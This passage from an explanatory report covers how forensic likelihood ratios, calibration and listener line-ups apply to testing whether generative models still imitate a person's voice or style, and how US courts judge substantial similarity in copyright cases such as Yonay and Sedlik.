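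where $E$ is the evidence, here the score. Say that scores around 0.62 have a density of 2.4 among same-person pairs and 0.3 among different-person pairs. (A density of 2.4 means that about 2.4% of the pairs fall in a band 0.01 wide around that score.) The ratio is 2.4/0.3 = 8, so the score is eight times as probable if the singer made both recordings.

The probability that she did also depends on the odds before anyone compared the recordings. If any of 100 women could have made the disputed one, and nothing else points to the singer, the odds on her are 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem multiplies these prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

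$$\frac{1}{99} \times 8 = \frac{8}{99}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{8}{8+99} \approx 7.5\%.$$

Counting gives the same answer. In 10,000 such cases, the singer made the recording in 100 and another woman made it in 9,900. About 2.4 of the singer's recordings and 29.7 of the others would score in the band around 0.62, so the singer made 2.4 of the 32.1 recordings in that band, or 7.5%.

The same score would give a probability of 89% if the prior odds were even, and 0.08% if they were 1 to 9,999. A similarity percentage therefore cannot be a probability of identity, and this includes the kind that the broadcaster David Greene cites in his lawsuit against Google. An examiner reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court.

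Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, explain the ratio in terms of similarity and typicality. The numerator measures how similar the two voices are, and the denominator measures how typical their shared properties are of other people. A cosine similarity measures only similarity. The density of 0.3 in the example is an average over all pairs of different people, but if the singer has a very ordinary voice, many strangers will score 0.62 against her. If the density among those comparisons is 1.2, the ratio drops to 2. For a singer with a very unusual voice, the density might be 0.03, and the ratio rises to 80. Morrison and colleagues therefore ask for scores that account for typicality before they are converted into likelihood ratios.

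The idea is older than the statistics. Yang and colleagues describe a classified 1944 Bell Laboratories report on identifying enemy radio operators by voice. The report suggested recording how common each speech characteristic was in the relevant groups of speakers, because a similarity that many people share reveals less than a rare one.

### Who else could it have been?

The denominator requires a relevant population, the group of people the disputed voice could have come from if it was not the singer's. Morrison and colleagues note that this can be a very large group, a small one or a single other person, depending on the case.

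The likelihood ratio depends on the comparison group, as the earlier example of false matches shows. Of 100,000 other people, 100 falsely matched the singer, and 95 of those were among the 5,000 women who shared her accent. Suppose the network accepts 95% of her genuine recordings. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.001, or 950, when the comparison group is all 100,000 people, but only 0.95/0.019, or 50, when it is the women with her accent.

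These ratios are consistent because they apply to different prior odds. Prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and a ratio of 950 give a probability of 0.9%, while prior odds of 1 to 5,000 and a ratio of 50 give 1.0%. Someone who starts from 1 to 5,000 because they already know that the speaker has the singer's accent, but then uses the ratio of 950, wrongly arrives at 16%.

In a removal test, the prompt often determines the relevant population. If the tester asks for the voice of a young woman with the singer's accent, any model that follows the prompt will produce a voice from that group, so comparing the result with the voices of men or foreigners will exaggerate its resemblance to the singer. For the illustrator, the population is other people who draw in ink and pale washes, including her copyists.

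### Calibration and the cost of confident mistakes

In a well-calibrated system, a likelihood ratio of 8, for example, occurs eight times as often for same-person pairs as for different-person pairs. If it occurs only twice as often, the system overstates the evidence fourfold. To prevent this, examiners add a final statistical step, fitted to pairs whose true status they know. This step can shift all the ratios up or down, and it can move them towards or away from 1.

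The usual measure of the result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or $C_{llr}$:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda_{s,i}}\Big) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j}\log_2\!\big(1+\Lambda_{d,j}\big)\right).$$

Here $\Lambda_{s,i}$ are the likelihood ratios for the $N_s$ same-person pairs and $\Lambda_{d,j}$ those for the $N_d$ different-person pairs. The penalty for a same-person pair with a ratio of 8 is $\log_2(1.125)$, or 0.17. If the system had given that pair a ratio of 1/8, the penalty would be 3.17.

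In a small test with two pairs of each kind, suppose the same-person pairs receive ratios of 8 and 4, and the different-person pairs receive 1/8 and 2. The average penalties are 0.25 and 0.88, so $C_{llr}$ is 0.56. If the system gave the last pair 1,000 instead of 2, that one confident mistake would raise $C_{llr}$ to 2.66. A system that gives every pair a ratio of 1, which provides no evidence either way, scores 1.

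Morrison and colleagues argue that 1 is the only logically justified pass mark. A system that scores just below 1 gives weak evidence, but several independent pieces of weak evidence can add up to substantial evidence. Because the pass mark is lenient, knowing that a system "passed" is of little use without the value itself. A value below 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration either, so the consensus also calls for a Tippett plot, which shows the full spread of ratios for both kinds of pair. The ratio from a case can then be compared with that spread. If the ratios in validation ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case produced 10,000, something has probably gone wrong.

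All of this depends on the recordings used for validation. One recording in each pair should resemble the disputed recording in length, noise, compression and speaking style, and the other should resemble the known one. There must be enough speakers, and none of them can appear in the training data. The examiner has to judge whether the recordings match the case closely enough, and should explain that judgement to the court. Morrison and colleagues advise the examiner to stop if no suitable data exist. A tester who compares three-second generated clips with studio albums needs validation pairs of the same sort, even if the system does well on long, clean interviews.

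### Standards and human examiners

Part 4 of the international standard ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), sets requirements for interpreting observations in all forensic disciplines, whether the opinion comes directly from human judgement or through a statistical model. ISO makes an exception where the analysis answers the question by itself, as when a laboratory test identifies a chemical. A similarity score can't answer the question by itself, so it needs interpretation. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Part 5 covers reports and testimony. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) recommend meeting the standard with likelihood ratios and with methods calibrated and validated under the conditions of real cases.

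According to Yang and colleagues, ENFSI, the European network of forensic institutes, has recommended likelihood ratios since 2015. Its 2022 manual on comparing voices by ear and acoustic measurement accepts that laboratories use different methods and that there is no universal scale of conclusions. Practice varies even more. In one survey of 39 practitioners in 23 countries, 41% used automatic speaker recognition, always together with human analysis.

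Facial comparison examiners also rely mainly on human judgement. They typically compare two photographs feature by feature, including the ears, nose, lips, hairline and any scars or moles, and then state how strongly the result supports one person or two. They rarely have figures for how common a given ear shape is, so they judge typicality from experience. Their method suggests checking generated portraits for rare features. An edited model that draws an actor's type of nose may have learned it from hundreds of other men, but that is a much less likely explanation for a small scar in the right place.

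Experts disagree about how to validate human judgement. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), a reply to Morrison by practitioners who compare voices by listening and measuring, rejects the idea that only one way is acceptable. The practitioners propose testing the competence of the individual expert. Either way, someone has to measure how often the examiner is wrong, and the judges in a removal test need the same check.

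### When nobody spoke the clip

A likelihood ratio is usually used to judge whether the singer spoke a clip. She did not speak a generated clip, so a high ratio in favour of "same speaker" means only that the clip resembles her more than it resembles other women.

*Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical test. A working forensic examiner used the standard software and procedures to compare 20 recordings of four Czech public figures with separate genuine recordings of them. The four genuine recordings among the 20 had likelihood ratios between 3.1 and 388. Clones from an older system, YourTTS, all had ratios below 1. Of the four full clones from ElevenLabs, a commercial service, three had ratios within the genuine range (32.7, 14.9 and 4.6) and one had a ratio of 0.002. The examiner knew that some recordings might be synthetic but did not flag the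 two clones with the highest ratios. In one of them, the average pitch had risen from about 88 to 114 hertz.

The software was not necessarily wrong. It compared "the same person spoke" with "another person spoke", so a good clone will score high. To distinguish a clone from the person's own speech, an examiner would need to know how often each produces such a score, and a good clone does so about as often as the person. Malinka and colleagues therefore want examiners to report identity and synthetic origin separately, and to leave origin open unless someone has validated a detector for the conditions of the case. Their study used four speakers, one examiner and clones made in 2024, so it shows that this failure happens but not how common it is.

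A removal test already knows the clip's origin. It has to replace "same source" with a more precise hypothesis, and each one needs its own comparison data:

| Question | The competing hypotheses | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model trained on her recordings, or it did not | Outputs from several models trained with her recordings and several retrained references, all given the same prompts |
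| Conditioning | The user supplied a clip of her, or a clip of someone else | Outputs from the same model for her clips and for clips of women with similar voices |
| Resemblance | The output is as close to her as her own recordings are, or only as close as another woman's voice | Genuine recordings of her and clips of sound-alikes, scored by a network or by listeners |

A nearly perfect clone of a singer's voice can be strong evidence that someone gave the model a sample of her voice and almost no evidence that the developer trained on her voice. Kim and colleagues found that a speech generator copied ten speakers almost as well after retraining without them as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clip from such a system scores 0.70 against the singer. That score has a density of 4.0 when a model trained on her receives her voice sample, 3.8 when a reference model retrained without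 her receives it, and 0.05 when the model trained on her receives another woman's sample. The likelihood ratio is 4.0/0.05, or 80, for conditioning on her voice and 4.0/3.8, or about 1.05, for training on it.

Resemblance is the hypothesis that matters for a claim about what the model can do. It doesn't concern source, so a developer can't refute it by documenting the training data. The claim that her data no longer influence the model is about training, and for that hypothesis the likelihood ratio will often be close to 1 even if the model did train on them.

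A tester who uses genuine recordings to convert similarity scores into predictions of listeners' judgements risks overstating how many people an imitation would fool. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking. The recordings were of 100 public figures and included clones and blends of two voices. For each of eleven networks, Tang and Groh fitted a line to the genuine pairs that predicted, from the network's similarity score, how many listeners would answer "same". On the synthetic pairs, every line was too steep and, at high similarity, predicted more "same" answers than listeners gave. Among networks trained to recognise speakers, the slope was 1.13 to 1.64 times the slope that fitted the synthetic pairs. Nearly all the synthetic voices came from one commercial system,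 so other generators may give different figures.

Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 study that used likelihood ratios to assess whether a recording is a deepfake of a particular person. The study found that the acoustic differences between genuine and cloned speech vary from speaker to speaker. If so, clones of other women's voices imperfectly predict how clones of the singer's voice will score, so the comparison data should include clones of hers.

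### OpenAI's Sky and Scarlett Johansson

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice called Sky, and many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI in the film *Her*. Johansson said she had declined an offer from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to license her voice, and that he approached her again two days before the launch. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it came from another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson.

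NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Scarlett Johansson's voice with Sky, a ChatGPT voice (*Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, NPR story on Michigan Public, 2024). The researchers used several AI models to compare Sky's audio from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even more similar.

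The laboratory also estimated the length of the vocal tract, the passage from the throat to the lips, and got the same result for both voices. Sky was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive, and Johansson was slightly breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". Another analyst found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024).

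The comparison with 600 actresses makes the result useful because it measures typicality, or how common that degree of similarity is among other speakers. About a dozen of the actresses were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was, which we couldn't have learned from her similarity score alone. But 98% is a rank, and readers could easily mistake it for the probability that the voice is hers.

Turning the rank into a likelihood ratio requires assumptions. Suppose a voice made from Johansson's recordings would put her in the closest 2% 95% of the time, while a voice made from a randomly chosen actress would do so 2% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.02, or about 48. But a company does not choose an assistant's voice at random. If one in ten of the actresses who suit the role sound enough like Johansson to put her in the closest 2%, the ratio falls to 9.5. Picking Johansson as the suspected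 source because the voice sounds like her weakens the evidence further. About a dozen of the 600 will be in the closest 2% for any voice, so people who look for a famous sound-alike have a good chance of finding one.

The scores also can't show whether OpenAI wanted a voice like Johansson's, because an actress hired for her resemblance to Johansson could sound exactly the same as one who resembled her by chance. Evidence of intent comes from other sources, such as the requests for a licence and Altman's one-word post, "her", on the day of the release.

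### Choosing the judges

How people judge an imitation depends on how well they know the voice. According to earlier research summarised by Tang and Groh, listeners recognise a familiar voice from long-term memory. With an unfamiliar voice, they compare the sound of two clips, which is much less accurate, and they tend to hear two recordings of one person as two people.

A clone that convinces strangers may fail with the person's friends, as *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of a friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Friends rated the clones equal to or below the recordings on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. These character ratings suggest that friends notice what a clone gets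 wrong, but they don't give a recognition rate. People can still recognise a voice from a flawed clone. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised a familiar voice from its clone and then compared the clone with the original.

The choice of listeners depends on whom the imitation might mislead. For a singer, that means fans and casual listeners, and for a private person, relatives and colleagues. Tang and Groh checked familiarity after each trial by asking listeners to identify the first speaker from four names or answer "I don't know". In 78% of trials, the listener did not pick the right name, even though all the speakers were public figures. Without such a check, a panel recruited as "fans" may consist mostly of people who don't know the voice.

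*Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) reports that listeners found clones of accented speakers less like the originals than clones of speakers with a standard accent. The networks' distances showed no such difference once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's own recordings vary. Judges who share the singer's accent can probably hear better whether the accent is gone.

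### Line-ups with sound-alikes

The judges also need to compare clips of different people, or a tester cannot tell recognition from a habit of answering "same". Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played 304 listeners pairs of clips from 220 speakers. For pairs of different people, they used a network to match each voice with the most similar other voice in the collection. The table shows the share of "same" answers in this study and in Tang and Groh's, which paired speakers of the same sex, age bracket and regional or ethnic group.

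| Second clip | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, same person | 100% | 69% |
| Clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine, different person | 11% | 26% |

A removal test has to report all three rows. On the middle row alone, the clones in the first study look far more convincing than Tang and Groh's, but the top row suggests that much of the gap comes from the recordings. Speakers in the first study recorded all their clips through the same web application. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, and their listeners failed to recognise the same person in almost a third of the genuine pairs.

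Sound-alikes chosen by a network may not be the people whom listeners confuse. Barrington and colleagues chose theirs with a network called TitaNet, but when Tang and Groh compared TitaNet's ranking of which speakers sound alike with their listeners' ranking, the correlation was only 0.38. It is safer to let a network propose 20 candidates and have a few listeners pick the closest. The same applies to look-alikes in a test of faces.

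In a line-up, judges hear or see a genuine sample and then several candidates, one of which is the edited model's imitation. The other candidates should be the same model's imitations of the sound-alikes, because a single synthetic clip among genuine ones would stand out as synthetic. The order should be random, and neither the judges nor the person running the session should know which clip is which. Judges must be free to choose none, because after a successful removal no candidate should sound like her.

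In a hypothetical test, 200 listeners each hear a different line-up of six clips, and 58 choose the edited model's imitation of the singer. Random choice would average at most about 33, so the model apparently still produces something like her voice. But when the edited model is replaced with a reference model retrained without her recordings, 51 listeners choose the reference's clip. Chance could easily account for the difference of seven, so the line-ups provide no sign that the resemblance comes from her recordings.

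Evaluators should ask judges who is speaking, not whether the clip is genuine, because a clip can sound artificial and still sound like the singer, or sound human but like somebody else. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time, but a second group recognised clones as artificial only about 60% of the time.

### Agreement between judges

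Two judges can have similar accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Malinka and colleagues had two forensic examiners label Czech sentences as genuine or synthetic. One labeled all 16 sentences from the genuine recordings correctly but caught only 4 of 16 from the ElevenLabs clones, for a total of 20 correct out of 32. The other caught all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the genuine ones synthetic, for a total of 21. A panel of judges like the first would miss most fakes, while a panel like the second would call most genuine recordings fake, so a report needs both error rates for each judge.

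Plain percentages of agreement can mislead when most answers are the same, as they should be after a removal that works. If two judges each answer "different" 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of clips by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Judges who agree on 88% of the clips have a kappa of only 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

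For larger panels, Tang and Groh split their listeners into random halves, checked whether both halves rated the same pairs as similar, and adjusted the correlation to the size of the full panel. This reliability was 0.87 for different genuine recordings of one person, with about 40 judgements per pair, and 0.58 for clones, with about 10. By the standard adjustment formula, raising reliability for clones to 0.8 would take about 30 listeners per clip. A panel of five friends is far too small to rank individual clips, though it can detect a large overall difference. The number of judgements each person makes should also be limited, since ten people supplied 30% of all the judgements in *VIPBench*.

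A panel's answers are evidence in the same way a network's scores are. In Tang and Groh's data, listeners answered "same" for 69% of genuine same-person pairs and 26% of different-person pairs, so one such answer has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If ten listeners all answer "same", their ratios can't be multiplied to get 2.7 to the tenth power, or about 20,000, because they heard the same two clips and a misleading resemblance will mislead them together. The correct approach is to treat the share of "same" answers as a score, and to measure how often shares that high occur for the singer's own recordings and for her sound-alikes.

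## How copyright courts judge similarity

In a copyright case, the court has to decide whether one work took too much from another. Forensic examiners compare samples to find out who produced them, but the parties in a copyright case may already agree on that. A generated drawing can therefore fool an illustrator's readers without infringing her copyright, and a summary of a novel can infringe even though nobody would mistake it for the novelist's own writing.

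### Copying and unlawful appropriation

A plaintiff in the United States must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of her work. To prove copying, she first has to show copying in fact, meaning that the defendant used her work rather than creating something similar independently. Direct evidence of this is rare, so plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are unlikely to be coincidental. She then has to show unlawful appropriation, which means that the two works are substantially similar in protected expression.

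Copyright protects the original way an author expresses something, but not facts, ideas, concepts or methods. Anyone may draw a fox in a raincoat with ink and pale washes, but an illustrator can object if somebody reproduces the particular fox she drew.

In *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, Asay (2022) examined a random sample of 1,005 opinions issued between 1978 and 2020 and found that courts spend little time on copying in fact. They mostly decide it by asking whether the defendant plausibly had access to the work, rarely compare the works for signs of copying, and usually find for the plaintiff on this issue. If a developer's records show the illustrator's drawings in the training data, access is easy to prove. The harder question is whether a particular output contains enough of her protected expression to infringe.

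### The Ninth Circuit's two tests

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, divides substantial similarity into an extrinsic and an intrinsic test. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison:

1. The plaintiff lists what the works have in common. For stories, the categories are plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events.
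2. The court filters out what copyright does not protect, such as facts, ideas and stock scenes.
3. The court compares what remains. This can include an original selection and arrangement of elements, even if copyright protects none of them individually.

The intrinsic test is subjective. Jurors decide whether an ordinary, reasonable person would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel". The plaintiff has to pass both tests.

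| | Extrinsic test | Intrinsic test |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the judge, before trial | The jury |
| Expert witnesses | Allowed | Barred |
| Can an appeals court correct the result? | Yes | Hardly ever |

The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity*, a commentary for judges who write jury instructions, calls the extrinsic test a question of law for the court, but in practice a judge who finds the answer debatable may leave this test to the jury as well. The commentary also requires the judge to tell jurors which elements copyright does not protect and how similar the works must be. Usually they must be "substantially similar", but they must be "virtually identical" when a subject leaves little room for variation, as in the court's standard example of a painting of a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas.

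### *Top Gun: Maverick*

On January 2, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided two cases that show how differently the tests can work. One concerned "Top Guns", a 1983 magazine article by Ehud Yonay about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots. Paramount bought the rights and made the film *Top Gun*. Yonay's widow and son later ended that agreement, as US law allows, and sued Paramount when it released the sequel *Top Gun: Maverick* in 2022.

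In *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (2026), the court ruled for Paramount on the extrinsic test alone. Judge Miller wrote that "what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected." For example, Yonay's article compares the wings of an F-14 fighter to an eagle's. Paramount's film has an F-14 with the same movable wings, but nobody in it makes the comparison. The film therefore shares only the design of the aircraft, which is a fact, and not Yonay's simile, which is protected expression.

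The family also relied on selection and arrangement, pointing out that both works have fierce but playful pilots and interrupt calm flights over the beach with violent dogfights. Miller considered these patterns too abstract for anyone to own. A plaintiff has to identify a particular, coherent pattern that the works share, and even a long list of common elements is not enough.

The family's expert, a screenwriter and film professor, found the works substantially similar. The trial judge excluded his opinion because it did not separate protected from unprotected elements. The expert had testified that "maybe nothing" in the article was unprotectable. Paramount's expert, a former Top Gun instructor, explained which parts of the article were factually accurate, which helped the judge filter them out. The appeals court approved both the exclusion of the family's expert and the use of Paramount's.

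The family has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, they argue that the Ninth Circuit's approach strips protection from works whose expression is inseparable from journalism about real events. The petition is scheduled for the justices' conference on December 4, 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Shosh Yonay, et al., Petitioners v. Paramount Pictures Corporation* (2026).

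### The Miles Davis tattoo

In the other case, the copying was not in doubt. The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik took a portrait of the jazz musician Miles Davis in 1989. He arranged Davis's fingers in a "Shh!" gesture and chose the lighting, clothes and camera angle. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced the photograph to make a stencil and tattooed Davis on a friend's arm, with the photograph beside her as a reference. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

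The jurors, who examined the arm in person, found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. Von Drachenberg had testified that she added shading and texture to the face, gave the hair more movement and left out the black background. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). It reasoned that the jury had found no substantial similarity under the intrinsic test and that appeals judges do not second-guess such findings. Because a plaintiff must pass both tests, the panel did not apply the extrinsic test.

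Two of the three judges, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, accepted this result only because earlier decisions bound them. They wrote that they would otherwise have found infringement and that the court should abandon the intrinsic test.

Wardlaw's main objection is that the Copyright Act excludes concepts from protection, yet jurors compare the "total concept and feel" of two works. The feel of a work may also come from unprotected elements. Ordinary viewers can miss copying, especially when the copy is in another medium, and experts are not allowed to point it out to them.

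Johnstone explains how the test came to be so vague. The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards. Most elements of the cards were unprotected individually, but the court used the phrase to say that their combination was original and that the defendant had copied it. In 1977 the court created the extrinsic test for similarity of ideas and the intrinsic test for similarity of expression. Judges then gradually moved more of the comparison of expression into the extrinsic test. By 1990 it covered every objective feature of a work, and only the jurors' impression remained for the intrinsic test.

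He also argues that the result favours defendants. A defendant can win before trial by showing that the works fail the extrinsic test, and can use the same test to overturn a jury's finding of infringement. A plaintiff almost always has to go to trial because judges may not decide the intrinsic test for her. If the jury rules against her on that test, an appeal is nearly hopeless, since the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under it.

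The usual argument for a lay test is that copyright protects the market for a work, and ordinary people make up that market. This is a good reason to ask them, but it does not explain why they should answer without guidance. The jurors also had little to compare the tattoo with. Realistic tattoos made from other photographs of Davis could have helped them judge how much of the resemblance came from Sedlik's choices and how much from Davis's face. Those tattoos would have served the same purpose as the sound-alikes in a voice line-up.

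Chief Judge Murguia's order in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) set aside the panel's opinion in June and sent the case to a larger group of the court's judges for a rehearing "en banc". The court granted only 15 such rehearings in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges at the autumn hearing to end the intrinsic test. They do not appear to have ruled yet, so the test still applies under the court's older decisions.

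### Other courts and the use of experts

Other appeals courts also rely on an ordinary observer, but many give the judge more control over what that observer compares. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) notes that in many circuits, courts must filter out unprotected elements before comparing the works. In the Ninth Circuit, a court can decide a case on the intrinsic test without any filtering.

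The Second Circuit, which covers New York, traditionally asks whether an ordinary observer would overlook the differences between two works unless he set out to find them. When a work contains many unprotected elements, the observer must be "more discerning" and disregard them. The Eleventh Circuit, in the southeast, treats separating protected from unprotected expression as largely a question of law. Its judges worry that jurors who see that most of one work was copied from another will find infringement even if the copied part is unprotected.

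The law is less tidy than these summaries make it look. Asay found no dominant method for deciding unlawful appropriation, even within many circuits. Courts typically combine several tests in one opinion.

Asay's study also found that courts rarely used expert evidence on copying in fact and used it more often on unlawful appropriation, contrary to a common belief. In a well-known 1946 case, the Second Circuit had held that experts could help show copying in fact but not unlawful appropriation. The study's sample consists of written opinions, so it shows what judges relied on, not what persuaded juries.

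Asay also found that defendants won overwhelmingly when an opinion discussed the limits of copyright, such as the rule that it does not protect ideas, and that plaintiffs won about as often when it did not. Discussing those limits may cause defendants to win, but Asay points out that judges may discuss them mainly in cases that defendants would win anyway.

### Whether copyright protects a style

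Courts and lawyers often say that copyright does not protect style, and some rulings support them. One court rejected a man's claim to a copyright in "the anime art style". Another refused to protect a candle company's label style, in which the photograph ran to the edge of the label.

Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, argues that the slogan "you can't copyright style" is wrong as a description of the law. He defines style as a combination of expressive choices in one work or a group of works. Each choice may be free for anyone to use, but copyright can protect the combination. In his opening example, a Reddit user in 2022 fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the resulting model. Its images have different compositions from hers but look strikingly like her work overall. Sobel thinks this kind of similarity may be infringement.

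The argument uses the same principle as the greeting-card case and the selection-and-arrangement claim in *Yonay*. Its success depends on how specifically the plaintiff can describe the combination. If the illustrator claims ink lines with pale washes, she will lose, because that is a technique. She has a better case if she can show that an output combines her three-stroke faces, unpainted eyes, inward-tilting houses and single red object in a grey street. Even then, a court might treat the list as Miller treated the fierce but playful pilots.

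Another difficulty is that a style usually extends over many works, while a plaintiff normally has to identify a work that the defendant copied. Sobel replies that courts regularly find protected expression in several works taken together. He describes this practice without endorsing it, and acknowledges good arguments for limiting protection to single works. He also thinks judges handle images badly, because the law requires them to analyze a picture's parts and respond to it as a whole at the same time.

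Under copyright law, the illustrator's combination may not be original to her if other artists used it before she did, but it is in principle still her original expression if they copied it from her later. But a tool such as ArtSavant, which tests whether an artist's work can be told apart from everyone else's, would rate her style as less distinctive in both cases.

Two recent rulings from a federal court in New York, both described by the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, allowed copyright claims over generated text to proceed. In one case, authors suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT produces summaries, outlines and sequels that infringe their books. The judge held that even a short summary may take protected expression if it captures the author's selection and arrangement of characters, structure and plot. In the other, news publishers sued the AI company Cohere, and the judge accepted that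 text could be substantially similar to an article if it closely followed the article's phrasing, structure and stylistic choices. Both rulings came at the stage where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and neither establishes that any output infringed or that similar style alone would be enough.

### When deleting the artist changes nothing

Dai and Gifford's experiments, in which removing any one artist from a large training set often left a generated picture almost unchanged, suggest a defence. In Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai says that a company could remove a copyrighted image, show that the output stays the same, and use this as an argument against infringement. The reasoning has four steps:

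1. An output infringes only if it copies the plaintiff's work.
2. If the work influenced the output, removing it from the training data would change the output.
3. Removing it changes nothing.
4. The output therefore does not copy the work, and the case is as if the developer had never had access to it.

The last step confuses access with copying. Access means an opportunity to copy, and a developer who trained on the illustrator's drawings had that opportunity regardless of what the model later produced. The deletion could weaken the inference from access to copying. A defendant who owned a novel can still argue that he wrote a similar scene independently, and a developer could use a deletion test to make the same argument about one picture.

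Even in this narrower form, the argument does not cover the copies of pictures that a developer has to make to train a model. Plaintiffs such as the artists suing Stability AI claim that this copying is itself an infringement. Whether it is fair use is a separate dispute. Yavuz notes that a company that proves an output untraceable could still be liable for how it trained the model.

The second step is also doubtful because, as Bogen and colleagues warn, copies and derivatives of the work may remain in the training data. Yavuz suggests that if a model produced something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and other indirect traces, a company could argue that the output did not infringe because the original was not in the data. But copying a work indirectly, through another copy, still counts as copying, so it matters where the parodies came from.

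Duplicate copies cause a problem even when nobody overlooks any of them. Suppose the training data contain the illustrator's drawing and an exact repost of it, and either one is enough for the model to reproduce the picture. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so by the reasoning above, the output copies neither, although it is a copy of both. Only removing both shows that the output depends on them. Dai concedes something similar on a larger scale when he says that the model would not exist if a company removed every artwork.

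The argument still has some force despite these objections. If an output stays the same after the developer removes the illustrator's drawings and every work derived from them, that is good evidence that the output did not come from her work. This holds only if the derived works are removed too, and only for the outputs tested.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a different conclusion from the same experiments. He told MIT that a working method of attribution would reliably show whether a similarity comes from copying or coincidence. Because the study suggests that attribution will fail for interesting models, he expects that courts "will need to resort to other methods for assessing copying". On this view, an unchanged output after deletion means that the test cannot distinguish copying from coincidence. The judge in the authors' case against OpenAI left the matter open,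 ruling that deciding how and why a model produced an output requires examining the facts.

### Similarity scores in court

A copyright court, at least under the extrinsic test, filters out unprotected elements when it compares two works, whereas a style network's score includes them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a style network gives the Miles Davis tattoo a similarity of 0.75 to Sedlik's photograph, and that other photographs of Davis average 0.65 against Sedlik's. Much of the 0.75 then comes from Davis's face, which Sedlik doesn't own. The remaining 0.10 may come from Sedlik's lighting and camera angle, but the score doesn't identify which choices were his.

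Comparing a score with those of similar works, as forensic examiners do, shows how unusual a resemblance is, but not whether copyright protects the shared feature. Both "Top Guns" and *Maverick* have a bar with a big brass bell, where anyone who breaks the house rules must buy a round for everyone. Few unrelated stories would share this detail, so a forensic examiner would treat it as evidence of a common source. It did not support the copyright claim, because the bar's customs are a fact about the real programme and copyright does not protect facts, however rare.

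Courts also compare particular works, while many style scores measure how close an output is to the average of an artist's pictures. A high score doesn't identify any picture that the output copied from. These scores would be more useful if courts accepted Sobel's view that a group of works can share a protected style, but the plaintiff would still have to describe the choices that make up the style.

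Courts do not set a numerical threshold for similarity. In the Cohere case, the judge declined to treat the percentage of copied text as decisive, because a short passage may contain the heart of an article. A tester who counts an output as an imitation when its similarity score is above 0.8 is using a cutoff that has no equivalent in copyright law.

*Quantifying Likeness*, by Drouillard, Spencer and colleagues, proposes a small model that artists can adapt to their own work. The model gives a similarity score and highlights the parts of a picture that produced it. It is meant to support an expert's analysis and make "substantial similarity" more explicit, not to replace legal judgment. The expert still has to filter out the elements that copyright doesn't protect, but the highlighting helps them check whether the score depends on the faces the illustrator drew or only on both pictures showing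 a fox.

No US ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have weighed a machine-learning score of stylistic similarity. In the Ninth Circuit, such a score could be used only as expert evidence on the extrinsic test, since jurors must apply the intrinsic test without experts. The exclusion of the Yonays' expert suggests that a judge would also exclude a witness who presented only a score, without explaining which similarities produced it and whether copyright protects them.

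## How courts decide that a voice or likeness is someone's

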